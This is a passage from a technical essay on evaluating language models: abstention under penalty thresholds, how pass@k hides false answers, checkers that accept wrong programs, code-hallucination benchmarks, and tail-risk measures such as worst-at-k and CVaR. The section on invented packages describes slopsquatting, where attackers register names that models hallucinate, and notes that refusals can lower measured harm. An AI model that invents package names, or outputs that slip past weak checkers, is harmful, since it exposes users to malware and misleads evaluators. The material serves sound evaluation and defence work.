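Kalai and colleagues gave the four models in their experiment thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

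Smaller models hardly respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although the rule requires it to rise.

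The models were mostly reacting to the wording, though an evaluator who saw only the 91% might conclude that they were following a strict threshold. When they had to answer, they got 35% to 61% of the questions right, so the added line must have suppressed many correct answers.

Moon also tested whether the models simply didn't know how confident to be. The prompt gave each model its own answer, the probability that the answer was correct and the scoring rule, then asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly, so they failed to apply the rule even when given the probability.

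Models can still base abstentions on confidence without following the stated rule. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B's confidence predicted both its errors and its abstentions well. With no threshold in the prompt, the model became more likely to abstain than to answer once its confidence fell below about 39%. That cut-off would suit a penalty of roughly 0.6, well below the 3 or 9 that a cautious application might need.

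One remedy is to apply the threshold outside the model, as Terven and colleagues did with their filters. Raising the threshold can then only reduce the number of answers. But the confidence scores must suit the questions they are used on. When Moon adjusted them on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, an external threshold of 0.75 did worse than adding the "I abstain" line.

Training models to follow the threshold has proved difficult. Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning with penalties that matched the threshold in each prompt. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the trained model's coverage by only 2.0 points, about the same as for a control version whose penalty never changed. One obstacle they describe is that the training compares several responses to the same question. If all of them are answers rather than abstentions, a higher threshold lowers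 every score by the same amount, so the differences between scores stay the same and the model learns nothing from the change. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which pursues the same goal, recounts two explanations for earlier difficulties. One is that training on the full range of thresholds makes learning noisy, and the other is that a single model may lack the capacity to optimize for every penalty at once.

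## What pass@k conceals about false answers

A model that guesses, with a 10% chance of being right each time, has a pass@10 of 65% (1 − 0.9^10), although nine in ten of its answers are false. A model that always abstains scores 0% and states nothing false. A third model shows the problem more clearly. Suppose it is right in 10% of attempts and abstains in the rest:

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | False answers per ten attempts |
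|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses every time | 10% | 65% | 9 |
| Answers correctly or abstains | 10% | 65% | 0 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The first two models have the same pass@k for every k, and the same pass^k. Only a count of false answers tells them apart.

Guessing works best when a question has few possible answers. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries*, tested a small Qwen model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The model solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts at each. Someone picking at random from the 30 values would have a 97% chance of finding the right answer within 100 tries.

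Their alternative is Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of attempts succeed. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, and that the weight shifts towards low thresholds as k grows. Thresholds below 10% carry 65% of the weight at k = 10 and almost all of it at k = 100. On five sets of mathematics problems, the Qwen model succeeded in at least 20% of its attempts on 14.9% of the problems, but in at least 80% of its attempts on only 1.1%.

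Cover@τ exposes lucky guesses but, like pass@k, it counts only correct answers. It would give the first two models in the table the same score at every threshold, so it can't replace a hallucination rate.

### When the checker accepts false answers

False answers do little harm if a checker removes them all. Suppose instead that the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the guessing model gives 100 right answers, all accepted, and 900 wrong ones, of which 45 get through. If attempts continue until the checker accepts one, then:

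share of accepted answers that are right = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 69%

The other 31% are false. More attempts don't help, because every newly accepted answer has the same 31% chance of being false.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the formula for a limited number of attempts. If a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, then:

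chance of ending with a right answer = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

For the guessing model, a is 0.1 and s is 0.145:

| Attempts allowed | pass@k | Ends with a right answer | Ends with a false answer | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 54.6% | 24.6% | 20.9% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 68.9% | 31.0% | under 0.1% |

An evaluator who scored the results with the same checker would see none of these false answers. With ten attempts, they would report a success rate of 79.1%, which is higher than the true pass@10.

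Wrongly rejecting right answers is a smaller problem. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, rejecting some right ones only means making more attempts. If it does accept some wrong answers, rejecting right ones also lowers the share of accepted answers that are right. For the checker above, that share would fall from 69% to 64% if it accepted only 80% of right answers.

Iyengar also proves that when a checker accepts every right answer, the gap between pass@k and the success rate a user gets is at most k times the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers. At a rate of 0.1%, pass@10 overstates success by at most one percentage point.

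### Limits on repeated sampling

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) warned that unit tests can accept wrong programs and reject correct ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect of accepting wrong programs. It checked programs with the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short programming problems, then ran the accepted programs on much larger test suites for the same problems.

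One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so it passed.

Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. For some models, the accepted programs were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could have matched GPT-4o's accuracy.

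Stroebl and colleagues also deducted points for accepting a wrong program, much as question-answering tests can penalize wrong answers. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested, even if computing was free. At high enough penalties, it was best to make no attempts. For the guessing model above, that happens when the penalty reaches about 2.2 times the reward, because its accepted answers include 100 right ones for every 45 wrong ones.

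The best limit on attempts is often low because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 50% chance per attempt of answering correctly on half the problems and a 1% chance on the rest, with the same checker, which accepts 5% of wrong answers. The share of accepted answers that are false rises from 13% after one attempt at each problem to 44% with unlimited attempts. The easy problems get an accepted answer early, so later acceptances come mostly from the hard problems, where wrong answers far outnumber right ones.

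Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers, because a proof that passes is correct. They also note that the best number of attempts was much higher for some models than for others, but couldn't explain why.

### What later work changed

Iyengar later finds that checkers accept a larger share of *wrong* programs when a stronger model writes them. This is compatible with the finding that weaker models fare worse, because Iyengar measures the share of wrong answers that are accepted, while the other finding concerns the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer. A weak model is right 10% of the time and the checker accepts 5% of its wrong answers, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and the checker accepts 20% of its wrong answers. The strong model's wrong answers are four times as likely to be accepted, but only 5% of its accepted answers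 are wrong, compared with 31% for the weak model.

Adding checkers helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. A majority vote among judges can even lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. This happens when voting raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones, as it did on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

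Stroebl and colleagues had left open what would happen if a model wrote the tests. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, found a serious weakness by adding one misleading sentence to programming problems without changing the task or its hidden tests. The models drew 64 programs per problem and picked one using tests that a model had written from the same description. For the largest Qwen model on HumanEval+:

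| | Original description | With the false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 64 programs was right | 90.5% | 84.0% |
| The chosen program was right | 85.8% | 72.0% |
| A right program existed but a wrong one was chosen | 4.7% | 12.0% |

The tests reflected the same mistake, since the model wrote fewer that could have contradicted the false sentence. Removing the sentence only from the test writer's instructions, while keeping the same programs to choose from, led to fewer wrong choices. The models are fairly old, but the result is a good reason to write tests from a separate source.

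Better checkers raise the limit directly. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a code checker accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. It accepted 26 once it stopped giving credit for printed output, and none once it also used hidden tests. That result covers only those 100 programs. Stricter tests can also reject correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes adding tests to 257 problems. The share of wrong programs accepted fell on 120 of them, but on 134 the new tests rejected some programs previously marked as correct. Some of those programs may have been wrong, and manual inspection confirmed this for one problem.

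Whether checkers more often reject good work or accept bad work depends on the benchmark. An audit in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 checker defects, of which 24 rejected good work and two accepted bad work. Those two still matter because extra attempts can make up for a wrongful rejection but not a wrongful acceptance.

### When a failed test counts as a hallucination

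Researchers use both success rates and hallucination rates for generated code, but they disagree about what a hallucination is. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, survey definitions that range from invalid syntax and invented functions to faulty logic, security holes and needlessly untidy code. They say pass@k treats any error that makes a program fail its tests as a hallucination.

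Under that definition, every failed attempt is a hallucination, so the hallucination rate for single attempts is 100% minus pass@1. Codex's pass@1 of 28.8% on HumanEval would become a hallucination rate of 71.2%, which adds no information. CodeHaluEval, a benchmark in the survey, counts only programs that have valid syntax but don't run as expected. This excludes syntax errors but still counts bad logic together with invented functions.

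A narrower definition of hallucination covers only references to packages, functions, parameters and other things that don't exist. Suppose one program calculates an average by dividing by the wrong number, and another calls `remove_nulls()`, which the data library pandas does not have. Both fail their tests, but only the second contains a hallucination in this sense. The distinction is useful because a list of the library's real functions would help with the second error but not the first.

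### Delulu

*DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures. Its benchmark gives a model a source file with a gap to fill, as a code editor's autocomplete does. Each of the 1,951 samples, which cover seven programming languages, pairs the correct completion with a false one. A Claude model wrote the false completions, which contain an invented method, parameter, variable or import. For example, the correct line `from PIL import Image` is paired with `from Pillow import Image`. Erfanian and colleagues ran every pair to confirm that the correct version worked and the false one caused the expected error, and three experts then reviewed the pairs.

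Pass@1 is the share of completions with which the file compiles and runs without errors. The hallucination rate is the share of completions whose text is more similar to the planted false version than to the correct one. Erfanian and colleagues tested 11 open models, including these:

| Model | pass@1 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 82.7% | 1.1% |
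| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 43.6% | 2.0% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 37.2% | 0.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 19.3% | 1.3% |

StarCoder2-15B has the lowest hallucination rate of all 11 models but the second-lowest pass@1, failing almost two-thirds of the time. A buyer who looked only at the hallucination rate would choose it. The StarCoder2 models often keep writing after filling the gap, which can break a file even when they haven't invented anything.

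The hallucination rate also covers much less than its name suggests. In one sample, the correct method is `route` and the planted false one is `endpoint`. A model that invented a method called `router` would probably not count as hallucinating, because its text would be closer to the correct version than to the false one. The 1.0% for the largest Qwen model therefore can't be read as the share of its completions that contain an invention, and some of the 15.5% that failed may well contain others. The benchmark already runs the code, so it could instead count the completions that raise one of the four expected errors, which would be a better measure.

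The two columns also have different denominators. Erfanian and colleagues calculate pass@1 over 950 distinct gaps and the hallucination rate over all 1,951 samples, because several samples can share the same gap and differ only in the planted error.

Delulu counts a completion as a pass if the file runs without an error, even if the completion does the wrong thing. Its pass@1 is therefore more lenient than a score from tests of the program's behavior.

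### RubberDuckBench

Programmers also ask models to explain code, and an explanation has no test suite. *RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) put 15 questions from code reviews of real projects to 20 models, three times each. Three of the researchers graded every answer by hand, deducting more for false or invented statements than for omissions. The team had also tried using a model as grader, but its scores were sometimes off by more than 20%.

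OpenAI's o3, then a strong model, had the fifth-highest score at 64.9%, yet it hallucinated in 10 of its 15 answers. Grok 4 had the highest score and the fewest hallucinations, and its results show how differently the measures can describe one model:

| Measure for Grok 4 | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score, with partial credit | 69.3% |
| Full marks in at least one of three attempts | 3 of 15 questions |
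| Full marks in all three attempts | 2 of 15 questions |
| Answers with a hallucination | 6 of 15 |

The second row is pass@3 and the third is pass^3, both counting an answer as a success only if it received full marks. Neither row distinguishes omissions from hallucinations. Some models with few hallucinations, such as DeepSeek-R1 with seven, scored lower mainly because they omitted relevant information.

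With only 15 questions, these rates are very rough. Ten out of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 38% to 88%. Mohammed and colleagues describe the average across models, 58.3%, as a share of responses in one place and of questions in another. Each question gets three responses, so the two denominators differ.

### Invented packages

Programs usually rely on packages, which are bundles of code that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name, an attacker can register that name and wait for someone to install the package, a tactic called slopsquatting.

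Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement, with 576,000 code samples from 16 models released up to mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, and 21.7% for open models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test with the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. He checked the names against the live registries in November 2026:

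| Model | Invented, share of package mentions | Responses with an invented package | Refusals or no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

DeepSeek, the only open model tested, now does as well as the commercial ones, but the best hallucination rate has not improved since 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo's was 3.59%. The results don't cover newer models or agents that can look up packages.

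GPT-5.4-mini is the worst of the five per mention but the best per response, largely because it gave no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts. Among its responses that contained code, the rate is about 3.1%, in the middle of the five.

An earlier version of Churilov's study gave rates of 4.6% to 6.1%. It used outdated package lists and marked some correct code as false, because a package's name can differ from the name a program uses to import it. For example, programs import the Pillow package as `PIL`. Correcting the checker lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

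The remaining danger is real but uncommon so far. All five models invented the same 104 package names, so one malicious package could reach users of any of them. About 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

### When tests are enough

The usual reply is that this matters little for code, because tests catch most such errors. A call to a function that doesn't exist normally fails as soon as the program reaches it, and the system can then discard the program and try again.

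This holds only if the tests run the faulty code. Lee and colleagues point out that some hallucinations appear only on particular paths through a program. If the code that handles a failed payment calls an invented function, tests in which the payment succeeds won't catch it. Running the faulty line isn't always enough either, as the program with the decimals shows, because the test must also use an input that makes the result wrong.

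Having a model review the code is a weaker safeguard than running it. Erfanian and colleagues tried eight models as reviewers on Delulu. The best, Claude 4.5 Opus, accepted 98.2% of the correct completions but also about 6% of the false ones. The team had deliberately kept false completions that fooled earlier reviewers, so ordinary ones may be easier to catch.

The reply also holds only if a rejected program does no harm before it is rejected. Invented packages break this condition, because a malicious package can run its code during installation, before the first test starts. More attempts increase the risk. At Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 2.34% of responses, programs for 100 separate requests have about a 91% chance of including at least one invented package.

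Checking that a package exists is not enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half the package names invented by small local models already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. Such a package may install without an error. A safer system compares every name with a list of approved packages before installing anything, and runs the tests in an isolated environment without passwords or access to live data. If it also logs the names it blocks, the evaluator can report how often the model invents packages, including in programs that never reach a user.

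## Measuring how bad the worst outcomes are

To count a wrong drug dose as worse than a wrong date in a biography, an evaluator has to assign each outcome a *loss*, a number that is zero for an acceptable answer and larger for a more harmful one. Tail measures then describe the largest losses.

### Assigning losses

If mistakes cost money, the loss can be the cost. In most other fields, experts sort failures into a few grades and assign a number to each. For *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a committee of doctors and technical specialists weighted 30 kinds of medical test question from 1 to 5 by clinical risk. An evaluator can calculate an answer's loss by multiplying the question's weight by the share of marks the answer missed. A completely wrong answer then has a loss of 5 on the riskiest kinds of question and 1 on the safest. The six models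 in the study, all now old, scored 13.3% lower on questions with a weight of 4 or 5 than on the rest.

Those weights depend on the question. In the Princeton study of agents, Rabanser and colleagues weight what the agent did. A language model reads the record of each airline task and looks for breaches of four rules, such as charging the right amount and verifying the customer's identity. A violation of low severity has a weight of 0.25, medium 0.5 and high 1. A run with several violations gets the weight of its worst one. Then:

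safety score = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations)

Suppose 100 runs include two low violations, one medium and one high. The chance of a violation is 4% and the average severity is 0.5, so the product is 0.02 and the safety score is 0.98.

Despite its purpose, this product is the average severity over all runs, not a tail measure, because runs without a violation have a severity of zero. Eight low violations in 100 runs would also give 0.02, and so would two high ones. Rabanser and colleagues therefore publish the two factors separately. But the severity factor can rise when an agent improves. If the agent above stopped committing its two low violations, the average severity of its violations would rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

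In the study, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most of their remaining violations were of low or medium severity.

The weights are a judgment, and they can determine the result. The Princeton scale makes a high violation four times as bad as a low one. A company might think that exposing a customer's data is 100 times as bad as a small overcharge. On that scale, the agent with two high violations is 25 times as risky as the one with eight low ones, although the two are equal under the Princeton weights. Evaluators should publish the number of failures at each grade so that readers can apply their own weights.

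### Worst-at-k

Worst-at-k is the expected score of the worst of k attempts at the same question. Suppose four attempts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, for a mean of 0.70. Among the six possible pairs, the lower score is 0.3 in three and 0.8 in the other three, so worst-at-2 is the average, 0.55. Worst-at-4 is 0.30, the lowest of the four scores.

With more attempts, it is easier to sort the n scores from lowest to highest, as s₁ to sₙ, and count the sets in which each one is the lowest:

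worst-at-k for one question = sum over i of sᵢ × C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k)

If every score is 0 or 1, worst-at-k equals pass^k. As with pass^k, the estimate is too high on average if an evaluator puts each attempt back before drawing the next, as *CARM* (2026) does with right-or-wrong answers. In the example, worst-at-4 would be 0.46 instead of 0.30.

The best-known use of worst-at-k is in HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria for grading the replies. GPT-4.1 does the grading, and it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. OpenAI's o3 averaged 60% and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 32%.

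TechRound reports that when models answered the same question 16 times, the worst score could be a third below the average. For o3, a drop of that size would mean a worst-at-16 score of about 40%. OpenAI's more recent *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports better overall results for GPT-5.5 Instant, and a 71% fall over two months in the share of health responses with at least one flagged factual problem. It doesn't give a worst-at-k score, and neither result shows whether the worst responses have become less harmful.

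Wang and colleagues used the same measure on 60 of their medical questions, with ten attempts at each. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 0.6 and 0.8 for k up to 3, but about 0.4 at k = 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Qwen model lost two-thirds of their scores by k = 10. MedGPT, a specialist medical model, did best but still lost about a third of its score. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes MedGPT, and DeepSeek-R1 graded all the answers, including its own, so the ranking of the models is less trustworthy than the general pattern of steep falls.

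Attempts that produce no usable answer complicate this measure. *CausalDS* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, reports a worst-of-3 loss only for tasks on which all three attempts were valid. Crashing on the hardest tasks could therefore improve a model's worst-of-3 figure. Readers can spot this because *CausalDS* publishes the number of tasks behind each average. Giving invalid attempts the maximum loss would avoid the problem.

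Worst-at-k also averages over questions, so a disastrous answer to one question may barely change the score. If a model's worst attempt dropped from 0.6 to zero on five of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, the overall score would fall by only 0.0006. Differences in severity are also lost when the scale stops at zero, since a useless reply and a lethal one can both score zero.

### Quantile loss and CVaR

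Two measures from finance describe the largest losses across a set of answers. The 95% *quantile loss*, which banks call value at risk, is the smallest loss that at least 95% of answers do not exceed. The 95% *CVaR* (conditional value at risk, or expected shortfall) is the average loss in the worst 5%.

Here are invented results for two models, with 100 answers from each:

| | Severe model | Mild model |
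|---|---|---|
| Losses | 95 of 0, four of 1, one of 20 | 76 of 0, 24 of 1 |
| Average loss | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 95% quantile loss | 0 | 1 |
| 95% CVaR | 4.8 | 1.0 |

The quantile loss is the 95th loss when the losses are sorted from smallest to largest. CVaR is the average of the five largest losses, which is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 20) / 5 = 4.8 for the severe model and 1.0 for the mild one. The two models have the same average loss, but the severe model has the lower quantile loss and the mild model has the lower CVaR.

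Acerbi and Tasche (2001) object in *Expected Shortfall* that value at risk ignores the size of losses beyond the cut-off. If the severe model's worst loss were 2,000 instead of 20, its quantile loss would still be 0, but its CVaR would be 400.8.

Their other objection is that value at risk can be low for each part of a system and high for the whole. Suppose an agent uses two tools, each of which independently causes a loss of 20 in 4% of runs. The 95% value at risk is 0 for each tool alone. But at least one tool fails in 7.8% of runs, so the value at risk for the agent is 20. CVaR doesn't have this flaw, because the CVaR of a whole system can never exceed the sum of the CVaRs of its parts. In this example, it is 16 for each tool and 20.6 for the agent.

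Tied losses, which are common with graded scores, cause problems for both measures. The severe model's 95th loss is 0 and its 96th is 1, so software that takes the fifth-worst loss as the quantile would report 1 and rate the two models equal. A common shortcut for CVaR averages every loss at or above the quantile. All 100 of the severe model's losses are at or above 0, so the shortcut gives 0.24 instead of 4.8. The safe method is to average exactly the worst 5%, including only as many tied losses as fit.

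The cut-off can also fall partway through a group of tied outcomes. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, give an example in which lower scores are worse. A system scores 0 in 4% of runs, 0.5 in 8% and 1 in the rest. The worst 10% of runs are the 4% that score 0 and another 6% that score 0.5, so their average score is 0.06 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 0.3.

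### When CVaR only rescales the failure rate

For answers marked right or wrong, with a loss of 1 for each failure, the worst 5% contains all the failures if they make up less than 5% of answers. The remainder of the tail consists of successes, so:

95% CVaR = failure rate / 0.05

| Failure rate | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 |
| 2% | 0.4 |
| 5% | 1 |
| 20% | 1 |

CVaR adds no information beyond the failure rate. When the failure rate is below 5%, CVaR is that rate multiplied by 20. Above 5%, CVaR is always 1, so a model that fails 6% of the time gets the same score as one that fails 60% of the time.

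Bourigault and colleagues prove that the same holds for graded losses. If the share of answers with any loss is smaller than the tail, CVaR is the average loss divided by the size of the tail. The severe model is exactly at this limit, with losses on 5% of its answers, and its CVaR is 0.24 / 0.05 = 4.8. CVaR separates it from the mild model only because the mild model has losses on 24% of its answers. Two models that both go wrong less than 5% of the time always rank the same on 95% CVaR as on average loss. To learn more about their worst failures, an evaluator must choose a smaller tail, such as the worst 1%, or publish the counts at each severity.

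Bourigault and colleagues compared two ways of dividing an evaluation budget among the steps of a multi-step process, one aimed at the tail and the other at the average. On questions about financial reports, where errors often made up a smaller share of outcomes than the tail did, the method aimed at the tail estimated CVaR less accurately than the other method in 15 of 16 settings.

### Questions, attempts and groups of users

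An evaluator who reports "the worst 5%" needs to say whether that means 5% of questions or 5% of attempts, because the choice can change which model looks worse. The steady and erratic models from the discussion of pass^k both fail 20% of attempts. The steady model has the worse tail over questions because it fails a fifth of them every time, while the erratic model fails each question only 20% of the time. The erratic model has the worse tail over attempts because it would fail at least once in ten attempts on about 89% of the questions, compared with 20% for the steady model.

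Repeated runs of an agent benchmark may vary the environment as well as the model's random choices. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) had agents collect trade records from a simulated service that injected faults and duplicate entries. Repeats used different seeds, which determined the data and faults. GPT-4o had the fifth-highest average of eight models, but its worst run scored 0.00. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, never scored below 0.787. Adding runs can lower a model's worst observed score but never raise it, so these comparisons need the same number of runs for every model.

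Looking at the lowest-scoring groups of users shows whether failures mainly affect certain people. If a medical model answers safely 60% of the time for pregnant patients and 96% of the time for everyone else, and pregnant patients ask 5% of the questions, its overall score is 94.2%. Wang and colleagues published separate results for 26 hospital departments and 11 patient groups. DeepSeek-R1's safety scores were fairly competitive in several surgical departments but lower in obstetrics and psychiatry. With so many groups, the lowest score will partly reflect chance, especially if that group has few questions.

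### SHARP

The most direct use of CVaR on language models is by Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, who tested 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three judge models rated each response from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. The ratings for one response, h₁ to h₄, combine as follows:

combined harm = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

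log-risk = −ln(1 − combined harm)

A response rated 0.5 on one dimension and 0 on the others has a combined harm of 0.50 and a log-risk of 0.69. One rated 0.5 on all four has a combined harm of 0.94 and a log-risk of 2.77. The second response's combined harm is less than twice the first's, but its log-risk is four times as high. Abhishek and colleagues prefer log-risk because the worst responses from most models cluster near 1 on combined harm.

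Their main figure is the 95% CVaR, which here is the average over the worst 45 or so prompts. Six of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Average log-risk | CVaR of log-risk | CVaR of combined harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 0.962 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 0.965 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 0.967 |
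| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 0.998 |

The figures Abhishek and colleagues published for the 11 models don't support their conclusion that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Whenever one model's CVaR of log-risk is at least double another's, its average log-risk is at least 2.8 times as high. The two measures rank all 11 models in the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places.

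The choice of scale has a similar effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a slightly better tail than Qwen3 on log-risk and a slightly worse one on combined harm, although both scales put individual responses in the same order. Such a change of scale can't reverse a ranking based on quantile loss, because quantile loss depends only on which response is at the cut-off.

CVaR was more useful for finding out what goes wrong in the worst responses. Factual unreliability made up 33% of the tail risk for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19% for Llama 3.3 70B. Bias was the largest part of Llama's tail risk, at 44%. A developer would try to fix the two models in different ways.

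The study has no human ratings to check the judges against. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both tested and used as judges, though they didn't know which model had written a response. Refusals can lower a model's measured harm, so a low score may partly reflect unhelpfulness. Each model answered each prompt only once, so a prompt may be in the tail because the model handles it badly or because of one unlucky attempt.

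### One grading error can change the result

Suppose a reviewer rechecks the severe model's worst answer and finds that it was harmless, so its loss should have been 0 instead of 20. The average loss falls from 0.24 to 0.04, and the quantile loss stays at 0. CVaR falls from 4.8 to 0.8, below the mild model's 1.0, so this correction reverses the ranking. A scoring error within the worst 5% changes CVaR by up to 20 times as much as it changes the average.

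Statisticians have long known about this weakness. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) cites work by Cont and colleagues showing that one additional data point affects CVaR much more than value at risk, and that the size of the point matters only for CVaR. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) proves that, for a family of measures that includes CVaR, even a tiny share of bad data can move the measure by any amount if the errors are large enough. A loss scale with a maximum limits how far bad data can move the measure.

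This sensitivity is also the reason to use CVaR, since a measure that ignored one false loss of 20 would also ignore a real one. It makes more sense to keep CVaR and have people regrade the worst answers by hand, since the worst 5% of 1,000 answers is only 50. If some of the 50 are harmless, the next-worst answers replace them and need checking too. Regrading the tail won't reveal dangerous answers that the grader marked as harmless, so the evaluator should also check a random sample of the rest.

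A tail measure can't correct for a grader that checks the wrong thing. The original grader for Zhang and colleagues' benchmark checked the format of the records and the agent's own report of its work. It scored a set of invented records at 0.987, the same as the correct records.

### Keeping CVaR below a limit

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, describe a way to hold a deployed model's CVaR under a chosen limit without retraining it. The method uses a cheap automatic score for harm, such as a toxicity detector, and a smaller set of human ratings:

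1. The developer draws many responses to each of a sample of prompts, and people rate them all.
2. For each possible cut-off on the automatic score, the developer keeps only the responses below it and records the worst human rating among those kept for each prompt.
3. The developer calculates the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts, adds a margin for sampling error, and picks the highest cut-off for which the result is within the limit there and at every lower cut-off.
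4. In use, the system shows only responses that score below the cut-off. It can keep sampling until it gets one, or decline to answer.

With a 95% confidence setting, the method has about a 95% chance of choosing a cut-off that keeps the true CVaR within the limit. This holds even if the automatic score is a poor guide to human ratings, though the system then has to discard more responses. In the experiment, the method kept CVaR within the limit on prompts it had not used to choose the cut-off. But the "human" ratings came from a second toxicity detector, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with real raters.

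The guarantee requires new prompts to come from the same population as the rated ones, so it no longer holds if users start asking about other things. The main version's guarantee is also only approximate unless the number of rated prompts is large. Two other, more cautious versions work with any number of rated prompts but reject more responses.

The guarantee also does not cover any single response. If loss is measured from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.25 on the average loss of the worst 10% of responses would still allow the worst possible response to 2.5% of prompts. A developer can also meet any limit by having the system decline more often, because the method assigns refusals a loss of zero. Reports should therefore list the share of prompts the system declines next to its CVaR.

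## Estimating failures too rare for the test set

If all 300 answers in a test are harmless, the measured CVaR and quantile loss are zero, even if the model occasionally gives a dangerous answer. The number of harmless answers still gives an upper bound on how often the model is likely to do so.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a model's true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

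(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

If a model gives 300 answers without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but a model with a failure rate above 1% would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

| Clean answers | 95% upper bound | Failures in a million queries at that rate |
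|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Showing that a model fails less than once in 10,000 answers takes about 30,000 answers with no failures. At a rate of one in 10,000, a service that gives a million answers a day could still produce 100 failures daily. One failure in n answers raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so an evaluator who wants to allow for one failure needs about 47,000 answers.

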